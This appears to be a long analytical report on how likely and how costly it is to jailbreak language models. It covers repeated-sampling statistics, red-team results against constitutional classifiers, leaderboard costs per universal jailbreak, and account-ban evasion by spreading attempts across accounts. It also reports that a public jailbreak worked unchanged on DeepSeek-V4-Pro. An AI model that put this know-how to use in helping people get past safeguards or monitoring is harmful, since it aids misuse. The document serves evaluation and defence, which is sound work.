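A tester can put an upper limit on p but can't show that it is zero. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if n independent attempts all fail, then with 95% confidence p is at most about 3/n. The rule comes from asking how large p could be before a run of n failures became a 1-in-20 event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 failures in a row, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.95. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a tester needs about three million attempts without a success.

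The 0.3% is an upper limit, not a best guess. The chance that a second thousand attempts would succeed depends on how many very hard requests there are. If every value of p were equally likely beforehand, the chance would be about 50%. If the share of requests still unbroken falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with an exponent of 0.3, the share after 2,000 attempts is about 81% of the share after 1,000 (2^(−0.3) ≈ 0.81), so the second thousand would break about 19% of the requests that survived the first.

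The rule also applies only to the attack the tester used. Another attack has its own p for the same request, and a thousand failures with the first attack do not limit how high that p could be.

### A hundred attempts that amount to one

An attacker who keeps sending the same text to a system with no randomness gets the same result each time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They tried each of 100 harmful requests 100 times, but their method always turned a given request into the same text, and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The results looked normal because every stored answer was real and small numerical effects in the software made some of the answers differ. But the hundred attempts at each request were in effect one attempt repeated, so the usual formula for ASR@N did not apply.

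The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment. As a check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. In the corrected experiment, the typical ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio can signal a mistake but doesn't prove one, because a classifier that blocks every attempt returns the same stock refusal each time.

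The defence determines what counts as a different attempt. Zhang and colleagues' tests included a separate classifier that screens each request before the model answers. This classifier always returns the same result for the same text, so resending a blocked request doesn't help the attacker. When the attacker varied the text, the number of requests successfully jailbroken on the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 13 to 57 out of 100.

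A defence called SAGE instead instructs the model to assess the request itself before answering, all within one generated text. The verdict is therefore as random as the answer, so an attacker who resends the same text gets a fresh verdict each time. On another open-weight model, Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, but an attacker with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests still succeeded on 12 of them. A separate classifier stopped only 95.6% of attempts, but the attacker succeeded on 10 requests. A developer who compared the two defences by the share of attempts they stop would have judged SAGE much better, even though it failed on slightly more requests.

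Zhang and colleagues advise developers to keep screening separate from answering and to make the screen's verdicts fixed. They measured only the effect on attacks, and a separate screen may add delay and cost or refuse more harmless requests. Their results also depend on how much help counts as a success. The attack that succeeded on 67 of 100 requests against Llama-3.1-8B under SAGE got operationally useful detail on at least 24 of them.

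In the argument from the curve, N should be the number of different attempts. An attacker who sends the same blocked text ten thousand times gets only one chance against a fixed classifier. Varying the text may give many more chances, but only if the classifier labels some of the variations differently.

### A target that moves

Open-weight models satisfy the third premise. A downloaded copy never changes, so an attacker can keep working on it indefinitely, and the developer can't patch weaknesses others discover. A hosted model is different because its developer can update the safeguards or ban the attacker's account during an attack.

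When p changes from one attempt to the next, the chance that every attempt fails is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. If no single attempt is certain to succeed, this product shrinks to zero only if the sum of the probabilities grows without limit. Suppose that p starts at one in 10,000 and the attacker can make 1,000 attempts between updates. If the updates don't affect the attack, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after the first round and 99% after 46 rounds. If each update halves p, the expected number of successes over all rounds is only 0.2, so the chance of ever succeeding is about 18%, however long the attacker continues.

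Developers respond to known attacks, though none can count on halving p with every update. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on the model. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access and trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It restored access on 1 July. An attacker who had built a project on that technique would have had to start again. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

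A fix for one jailbreak technique may not stop others, and outsiders can't always check whether the fix works. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying how effective the final version was.

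Attackers also improve, which can push p back up. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's testing, Davies (2025) said that whenever defenders had made progress over the previous two years, his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks. Whether the probabilities add up without limit therefore depends on which side improves faster, which a curve measured on a frozen model can't show.

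### What expert testers have broken

The failure of these premises doesn't show that any particular model is safe, and the direct evidence is discouraging. The Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025, including systems with several layers of safeguards. These jailbreaks reliably got the systems to give forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

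Breaking every model in a finite sample doesn't prove that every model can be broken. The Institute has studied more than 30 systems. Even if it had attacked the safeguards of 30 and broken them all, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 10% on the share of similar systems whose safeguards would hold. It would still be rash for a developer to assume that its own model is one of them.

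The Institute also measured how long its experts needed to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to comply with requests for help with biological misuse. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The second required a new universal jailbreak and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Once developed, the two attacks worked about equally well. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop something similar.

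The 40-fold rise comes from comparing two systems in one of the best-defended domains, so it does not show a trend across the whole industry. Davies's team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harmful request. Among the newest models from different developers at the time of his talk, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. The Institute attributes such differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences and where it applies them. A classifier built to catch biological requests may not catch requests related to fraud, so the same model can be very hard to jailbreak for one request and very easy for another.

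The Institute also cautions that compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because its measure doesn't cover whether the model's answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

These results support the conclusion that models can be broken, but they provide little evidence for the argument from the curve. The curve describes repeated attempts that aren't adjusted after failures. Expert testers study a system, notice what gets through and redesign the attack, and they measure their effort in hours of skilled work. An expert might therefore need only an afternoon to break a model that had resisted a hundred thousand random variations.

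### Constitutional classifiers under sustained attack

The most detailed public record of such attacks concerns Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. In the first version, one classifier read the request, and another monitored the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through if the text so far looked likely to become harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people, some of them experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

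Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak Anthropic's prototype. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and nobody got more than six answers that were about as detailed as that model's. The participants did extract some harmful information, and the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for Anthropic to use it in a product. A later version increased refusals of ordinary user requests by 0.38 percentage points.

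One submission at first looked like a universal jailbreak because a software error let the model briefly continue its answer after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers. But an attacker could still exploit such an error, so a deployed system can have a much higher p than its classifiers do.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported tests of four successive systems. Red-teamers now had to get answers to eight questions, for maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last column below shows the number of attacks that got answers to all eight in that much detail.

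| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Fully universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older: separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Successor: one classifier reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Intermediate: a cheap screen passes suspicious cases to a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final: a probe of the model's internal activity is the first screen | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

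The older system was a version of the 2025 design. Attackers found no universal jailbreak in the first 3,000 hours, but further attempts against a version suited to everyday use produced four, after an average of 27 hours' work each by the finders' own estimates. The successor read the request and answer together, which helped. The only fully universal attack on it took 100 hours to develop. The final system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, which exposed one high-risk vulnerability, found after 30 hours. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary user requests.

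The downward trend is plausible but rests on small counts. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems by replacing half of the questions, altering the rewards, and giving participants sample questions to help them.

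Participants in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts on the intermediate system without finding a fully universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, such attacks should succeed at most about once in 190,000 attempts. But a footnote reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The limit applied only to the programme's participants, who were less skilled than these experts. The clean result for the final system may also not hold against more skilled attackers.

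### Tests of newer models

Tests of models released in 2026 show a similar pattern. OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 that would have taken a single A100, a common AI chip, more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation for the model, reports that the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks it knew of, and the Institute expected further work to uncover similar ones.

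GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July 2026. The two findings are compatible because FAR.AI applied the same tests to several models, whereas the Institute's experts tailored their attacks to this one, and OpenAI fixed known weaknesses between the two evaluations. A model can withstand one team's attacks and still be broken by a team with different methods or a different budget.

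In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model based on deep learning, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. In one of its tests, automated attackers adapt over several turns of conversation, and the defence counts as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. This measure is the complement of ASR@N, and is far more demanding than the average share of attacks refused.

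In another test, OpenAI removed the classifiers and used a fixed set of prompts written by automated attackers. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biological prompts, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap exaggerates the improvement because the prompts were designed to break earlier GPT models. But half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so training against the same attacker does not fully explain Astra's result.

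OpenAI then had four private red-teaming organisations test the model together with its classifiers. They found no jailbreak that both got past the policies and left the model able to do the harmful work well. OpenAI's own automated search found new techniques for getting help with developing software exploits, and the company added countermeasures. Its search had advantages that outsiders lack, including access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard rules. One measured part of the effort took about 200,000 A100-hours. If OpenAI had relied only on the four outside teams, it would have released the model with those weaknesses.

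Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had bypassed Claude Fable 5's filters in less than 48 hours and extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the model. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and minor ones, which reach only into the safety margin or into ambiguous requests. It rated all the jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor.

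Anthropic was judging its own product, but others could check the reason it gave in the Amazon case. Every other model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. A jailbreak adds little to what a misuser can do if it unlocks only what weaker models already offer.

### Breakable by whom

"Every model can be jailbroken" may mean that a jailbreak is possible in principle, that experts have achieved one, or that a particular person trying to misuse the model could achieve one. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

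It is close to a truism that any useful model can be broken in principle, and the companies accept this. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make a model fully robust. A regulation that required full robustness would rule out nearly every model. Myle reports in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* that the US government demanded this of Fable 5 in June 2026, and that experts warned it would halt the release of all leading models.

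The evidence that experts can break a model is much stronger, but the experts often have help. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, it could use unreleased prototypes and versions of the model without some of the guardrails, and it could see the company's internal policy guidance and the monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI also switched off some defences so that the testers could probe the others separately. A misuser has none of this help, but a determined one may have months to work, compared with the hours the Institute reported.

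Whether a misuser can break a model depends on their skill and how many attempts they can make, as well as on the model. Sharma and colleagues point out that a non-expert can't check the model's answers, and so needs a jailbreak that is reliable as well as universal. Testing of the final constitutional classifier system found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which implies a chance of roughly 0.05% for someone who makes 100 attempts and 63% for someone who makes 198,000. These figures assume that the misuser is as skilled as the people in Anthropic's reward programme, and that the system neither changes nor bans anyone. Because they rest on a single success, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 36,000 attempts or as low as one in several million.

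## What an attack costs in money, time, attempts and accounts

Someone who attacks a hosted model pays for each attempt, waits for the answer and risks losing the account. The expense, the waiting and the risk all grow with the number of attempts, so attempts are a useful unit for comparing attacks. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for comparing attacks at equal numbers of calls to the target model. Every attack calls the target, but only some also use a second language model to write prompts. A tester can count calls exactly but can only estimate how much computing a commercial model uses per answer. Providers also limit how many calls a customer can make and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests.

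Which attack works better can depend on the number of calls to the target model, as it did in Feng and colleagues' comparison on GPT-4.1-mini. In tests by He and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, an attack in which a second language model refines the prompt had a success rate of 60.5% after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, but it trailed Best-of-N after 100. Of the 11 attacks in the study, the most efficient in its use of calls succeeded on 98.7% of requests across five models, with an average of 3.9 calls to the target per request. It needed so few because it used a model of its own to rewrite its prompts many times. He and colleagues count that work separately, since it uses the attacker's computing power but not their access to the target.

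### The price of one answer

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. At a price of c per attempt, the expected cost is c/p. With p = 0.01, the average is 100 attempts, but the number varies widely by chance. Half of attackers would succeed within 69 attempts, and about one in twenty would still not have succeeded after 300.

Over many requests, the average bill depends mostly on the hardest ones. Suppose again that p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average number of attempts is then

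average of 1/p = (α + β − 1)/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less

When α = 0.4, each tenfold increase in difficulty leaves about 60% fewer requests. Each request costs ten times as much, so each harder group costs about four times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Feng and colleagues estimated α for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B and got values between 0.16 and 0.81, all in the range where the total is infinite.

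Whether the average number of attempts is infinite depends on the assumed distribution of p near zero. Under Biroli's log-normal distribution the average is finite, though it can be very large. For a fixed list of requests it is finite unless one of them has a p of zero. In practice, attackers also give up at some point, so the table extends the earlier example (α = 0.4, β = 4) to an attacker who stops at the first success or on reaching a limit.

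| Limit per request | Requests broken | Average attempts per request | Attempts per additional broken request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89% | 170 | |
| 10,000 | 96% | 700 | 8,300 |
| 100,000 | 98.3% | 2,800 | 83,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.3% | 11,200 | 830,000 |

The last column shows the number of extra attempts per extra success, compared with the row above. Each extra success takes ten times as many attempts as in the previous step. In every row, about 60% of attempts go to requests that never succeed.

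Real tests show the same imbalance. When He and colleagues ran Best-of-N on GPT-4o with a limit of 100 calls per request, it succeeded on 54.5% of requests and averaged 64.2 calls per request. The requests that failed used all 100 calls each, which made up 71% of the total. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, 53% to 71% of the jailbreaks found within 10,000 attempts on Claude and GPT models came in the first 100, compared with 22% to 30% on Gemini models.

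### The price of a whole project

Someone with one question can accept a high failure rate and try a different question if the first doesn't work. A person trying to carry out a technical project may need answers to many specific questions, and the hardest can delay the rest.

Suppose the project needs answers to 20 requests, the requests are independent, and their difficulty follows the same distribution as in the table. With up to 1,000 attempts per request, the attacker has an 89% chance of getting any one answer, but about a 10% chance (0.89^20) of getting all 20. The chance of getting all 20 rises to 42% with up to 10,000 attempts per request and to 71% with up to 100,000. To reach 90%, the attacker would have to be willing to make up to about 1.9 million attempts per request. Most requests would succeed long before that, so the attacker would make about 320,000 attempts on average across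 all 20.

At 1,000 attempts per question, the chance of completing the project is 10% if the attacker needs all 20 answers, but 64% if any 18 would do. An attacker may also find a missing answer in a textbook or get it from another model. If a project's questions tend to be all easy or all hard, the chance of getting every answer is higher than these figures, and so is the chance of getting very few. The most dangerous questions are probably harder than average because developers concentrate their safeguards on them, which would lower the chance of completing the project.

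### How a universal jailbreak changes the price

With Best-of-N, the attacker pays separately for every question. A universal jailbreak replaces most of that expense with a single fixed cost, F, for finding a method that works across the domain. For a project of m questions, the two bills are roughly

separate searches: c·(1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₘ)

universal jailbreak: F + m·c/q

where q is the chance that an attempt using the universal jailbreak succeeds. If q is 75%, twenty answers take about 27 attempts once the attacker has the method. The very small values of p that dominated the first bill no longer matter, and adding another twenty questions costs almost nothing.

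The saving is smaller if the jailbreak always fails on the same questions. FAR.AI's leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. If a jailbreak at that threshold fails at random, the attacker can get the missing answers by trying again. But if it fails every time on the same quarter of the requests, about five of the twenty questions would go unanswered, and the attacker would need a second jailbreak that works on those.

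Attackers can also share the fixed cost or reuse a method on another model. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15% to 50% of attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) also worked on other models. If ten attacks each have an independent 15% chance of working on a new model, there is an 80% chance that at least one will work. Assuming independence overstates this chance, because a safeguard that stops one attack often stops similar ones. Developers also patch exact prompts that circulate widely, so an attacker who relies on a published jailbreak may later need a new one.

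### What testers paid

The lowest published cost is the $9 that Hughes and colleagues spent in 2024 on 100 Best-of-N attempts against GPT-4o, which succeeded on 50% of 159 requests. Each attempt cost less than a tenth of a cent if the $9 covered all 159 requests, or nine cents if it covered only one.

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured the price of a universal jailbreak on current models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, most of them from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It built 1,000 attacks from random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber requests.

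Because most attacks fail, FAR.AI tested them in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, with the same cutoff, and finally on the full set of 72, where an attack had to succeed on at least 75%. An answer counted as a success only if automated judges rated it compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed.

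| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-built attacks | Average spending per universal jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

A jailbreak counts in this table if it is universal in at least one domain. Someone picking random combinations would need to try about 16 on Grok 4.5 and 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro to find one. By comparison, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had also found.

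The averages divide FAR.AI's total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, but an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost for an attacker who screens attacks on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first universal jailbreak. They count near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery and give less weight to those that barely reach the threshold. Outside biology, the estimates are $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Without the eight-request screen, the attacker would pay roughly five to eleven times as much.

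The estimated cost of exploiting the same weakness can change several-fold depending on how it is calculated. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24 per jailbreak, while the estimate for an attacker who needs only one is $206. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their estimates, the dollar amounts changed but the ranking of the models did not, so the ranking is more reliable than any particular price.

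For the models that withstood the attacks, the report gives a lower bound of $14,200 on the average cost of finding a successful attack by continuing the same kind of search. This comes from the rule of three, which puts the share of such random attacks that work at no more than about 0.3%. A lucky attacker could pay less. If the true rate were 0.3%, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first $1,500 of spending. A better method could also be cheaper, as the UK AI Security Institute's quick successes against GPT-5.6 suggest. FAR.AI left out attacks that learn from the target's responses, which cost more to run but can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

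Biology was the only domain in which the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. FAR.AI's expert had found ten for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none on Grok 4.5. This is encouraging, but some universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted because the judges were least reliable in biology. They missed 20 of the 60 biological answers that people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. If they missed a third of the successes for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses are probably less even than that, since the search found universal jailbreaks for explosives despite a 27% miss rate, which would have kept every score below 75% if the misses were even.

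The leaderboard also allows a rough estimate of the price per attempt. FAR.AI's average costs imply that the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The first stage alone took 40,000 attempts on each model, so each attempt cost at most about 9 cents on Grok and 13 cents on Gemini. The 320,000 attempts in the 20-question example would cost $32,000 at ten cents each and $320 at a tenth of a cent. A universal jailbreak that cost a few hundred dollars would be much cheaper than separate searches at ten cents per attempt, but about the same price at a tenth of a cent.

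These sums exclude the attacker's labour. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has its toolkit, and the experts in Davies's tests needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse. Five hours of a skilled person's time could easily cost more than the model calls.

An attacker can also switch from the best-defended model, Claude Fable 5, to a less defended one such as Grok 4.5, so the relevant price for any given answer is the lowest price of jailbreaking a model that can provide it. That may be higher than the lowest price on the leaderboard, because the cheapest model to jailbreak may give wrong answers. FAR.AI did not check the jailbroken answers for accuracy.

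### How often attacks succeed in an open competition

FAR.AI used fixed attacks, but people can change their approach after each failure. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which participants attack anonymous models. Its challenge of 16 to 27 November 2026 ranked 24 models by the share of attempts that succeeded. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports rates from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra (about one success in 330 messages) to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (about one in 9).

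The tracker lists 4,508 participants, 5.7 million messages and 157,308 successes across 26 models. These totals appear to cover this challenge alone, since Gray Swan's 19 challenges together have tested 147 models. The overall success rate was 2.8%, or one success in 36 messages, but only 1,179 participants (26%) had any success. At a constant rate of 2.8%, a person who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of at least one success, so many participants must have sent very few messages or been much less successful than average. The overall rate from a competition like this understates how many messages most people would need for a successful attack.

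Averages over requests are misleading in a similar way. Gray Swan also tests new models with a set of jailbreak attacks for biological weapons. The attacks succeeded in 2.9% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% on GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon, all released in November 2026. A rate of 3% could mean that every request succeeds about once in 33 attempts, so an attacker with a particular question can expect to get an answer after a few dozen attempts. It could also mean that 6% of requests succeed half the time and the others never do, in which case the attacker will probably never get an answer.

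A challenge held in March and April 2025 gives a rough idea of what it costs to pay people to attack AI systems. Gray Swan (2025) reports 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts and $171,800 in prizes, or about $2.80 per success. The prize money is a poor guide to market wages, since many participants will have worked for nothing. The 3.4% success rate is not comparable with the 2.8% of November 2026, because the earlier challenge tested AI agents.

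### Accounts and bans

So far, the attacker has been free to continue for as long as the money lasts. On a hosted model, the developer can end the attack by banning the account. Suppose the safeguards flag a share f of the attacker's attempts, and the developer bans an account after k flags. An account then lasts about k/f attempts. If replacing it costs the attacker an amount a, the expected price of one answer becomes

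(c + a·f/k)/p

In an invented case, the safeguards flag half of all attempts, ten flags lead to a ban, and a new account costs $10. Each account then lasts about 20 attempts. If the request gets through once in 1,000 attempts, each account has a 2% chance of success, and the attacker will need about 50 accounts on average. At ten cents per attempt, the model calls cost $100 and the accounts cost $500. The 20-question project, with its 320,000 attempts, would use about 16,000 accounts. Organising that many accounts could be harder than paying for them.

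The calculation is sensitive to f, the share of attempts that are flagged, which depends on the attack as well as the safeguards. If f were only 5%, each account would last 200 attempts and the attacker would need about five accounts. A developer that counts only classifier blocks will have a lower f than one that also counts the model's refusals.

The developer can compensate by banning accounts after fewer flags, but this also bans more honest users. The final version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. If every such refusal counted as a flag, an honest user who sent 50 messages a day would get a first flag after about 40 days, on average, and a tenth after about 400. A ban on the first flag would remove many honest users, and even with a limit of ten, old flags need to expire so that regular users don't eventually reach it. The problem is worse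 for people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. A biologist with 5% of messages flagged would reach ten flags after about 200 messages.

Bans are most effective against attacks that need many attempts. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated attack that cost $330 and took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, and cost $210 and took 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. The accounts used were exempt from bans. In the invented case above, 660,000 queries would use up 33,000 accounts, which would cost $330,000. The $330 and $210 figures do not include the months the researchers spent developing the attack.

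An attacker might spread the attempts over enough accounts that none reaches the limit. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that developers monitor large batches of interactions as well as individual ones. A developer that compares activity across accounts could notice thousands of related requests even if each account sent only a few. It could then ban all the accounts involved and use the requests to improve its classifiers before the attacker finished.

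Monitoring of this kind gives much less protection against an attack that needs few attempts. He and colleagues designed an attack to use few calls, and it succeeded on 85% of their test requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls per request, which is about how many calls one account lasts in the invented case. A finished universal jailbreak can be even harder to detect. The search for it may produce thousands of flags, but if the classifiers don't recognise the result, f falls almost to zero and the attacker can ask the remaining questions from a single account. Account bans don't affect an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately.

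## Which misusers can pay that cost

A price of a few hundred dollars can deter someone acting on a whim, but not an intelligence service. Definitions published by the research organisation RAND allow a rough comparison of attackers' resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) sorts attackers into five levels by people, time and money. The lowest level is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The highest is a state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

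RAND drew up these levels in 2024 to describe people who steal AI companies' secrets, so applying them to jailbreaking is an assumption. The table adapts them to four kinds of misuser. Entries without an asterisk follow RAND's second level for the determined individual, its third for the skilled group and its top two for the state. An asterisk marks a further assumption.

| | Casual misuser | Determined individual | Skilled group | State |
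|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | about 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Time | minutes to hours* | several weeks | several months | a year or more |
| Money | under $100* | up to $10,000 | up to $1 million | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Skill | none, copies others* | little at first, can learn* | experienced security professionals | specialists in many fields |
| Accounts | one* | several* | many, some of them stolen* | as many as it wants, or its own models* |
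| Fear of being caught | high* | depends on the motive* | moderate* | low* |

The casual misuser falls below RAND's lowest level, which assumes several days of work and some professional experience. RAND's second level describes a capable hacker. A person planning a chemical attack may know nothing about computer security, so the table lists the determined individual with the second level's money and time but less skill.

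A casual misuser could afford to search for a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, the weakest model on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Finding one cost $58 on average, or $24 for cyber requests. But the search also needs software that builds and tests large numbers of attacks, which a casual misuser is unlikely to have. Casual misusers therefore depend on jailbreaks that other people have found and published.

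A determined individual can easily afford the few hundred dollars that FAR.AI estimates it costs to jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are close to the limit of what such a person can afford. If random attacks on them succeed at the highest rate consistent with FAR.AI's results, a jailbreak costs $14,200 on average, and a $10,000 budget has about a 50% chance of producing one. One example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level, assumes a novice attacker with $30,000, which would raise the chance to 88%. The true success rate may be far lower, or zero, but at this rate the chance of a jailbreak depends heavily on the assumed budget, which is a guess.

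Time limits this person more than money does. Four weeks of full-time work is 160 hours, and the one fully universal attack on the second generation of Anthropic's classifiers took an experienced red-teamer 100 hours. A beginner would probably need many more.

A team of ten professionals working for three months has nearly 5,000 hours, more than the estimated 3,000 that participants spent on Anthropic's first public test. The team could also spend $1 million on a long automated search, which would be more likely than not to succeed even if only one random attack in 34,000 worked. They would find it harder to keep enough accounts open without attracting attention.

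A state could afford any price on the leaderboard. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year at the $10 million level. A state can also hire experts or train its own model. A commercial model's safeguards can inconvenience a state and give the developer a chance to notice it, but they can't prevent the state from getting the knowledge.

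### One expert and many copies

One person can find a universal jailbreak and post it for everyone else. Because misusers don't all have to find their own, each rise in price won't necessarily remove another group of them, even though this comparison suggests it would.

Suppose that 10,000 people want to misuse a model and 100 of them could find a universal jailbreak on their own. One of the 100 posts a jailbreak online, and it reaches a fifth of the others before the developer patches it. The number who can get harmful help rises from 100 to 2,080. If the developer had made jailbreaks hard enough to find that only 50 people could do it, the total would still be 2,040. If it had instead patched the jailbreak in time to halve its reach, the total would be 1,090. Once somebody has shared a jailbreak, patching it quickly reduces the total far more than making jailbreaks harder to find.

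A high price can still prevent sharing by limiting how many people find the jailbreak. If each finder has a 2% chance of posting the method, the chance that at least one posts it is 87% with 100 finders, 64% with 50 and 18% with 10. Finders also have reasons to keep quiet, since the developer can read a published jailbreak too. Anthropic's reward programme gave them another reason by paying up to $35,000 for a report.

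FAR.AI came across a shared jailbreak that had outlived the model it was written for. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request that they put to it directly. They then tried three attacks that need no advanced skill:

| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
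|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, copied unchanged | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Second attack | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Third attack | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Success rates were between 98% and 100% in every domain, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The public jailbreak was written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. Anyone who can send the model a message can use it. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ordinary ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so an attacker loses little by using it.

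The times come from professional red-teamers, and a novice might be slower with the second and third attacks. But copying a text takes no expertise, and even a casual misuser can spare 15 minutes. Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have blocked a jailbreak that had been public since the previous model. It can't block jailbreaks on copies that people have already downloaded.

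A copied jailbreak is also less useful for a long project than for a single question, because the developer of a hosted model may patch it before the project ends. A misuser can ask twenty prepared questions in an afternoon, but if something goes wrong in the sixth week, they will have new questions and the jailbreak may no longer work.

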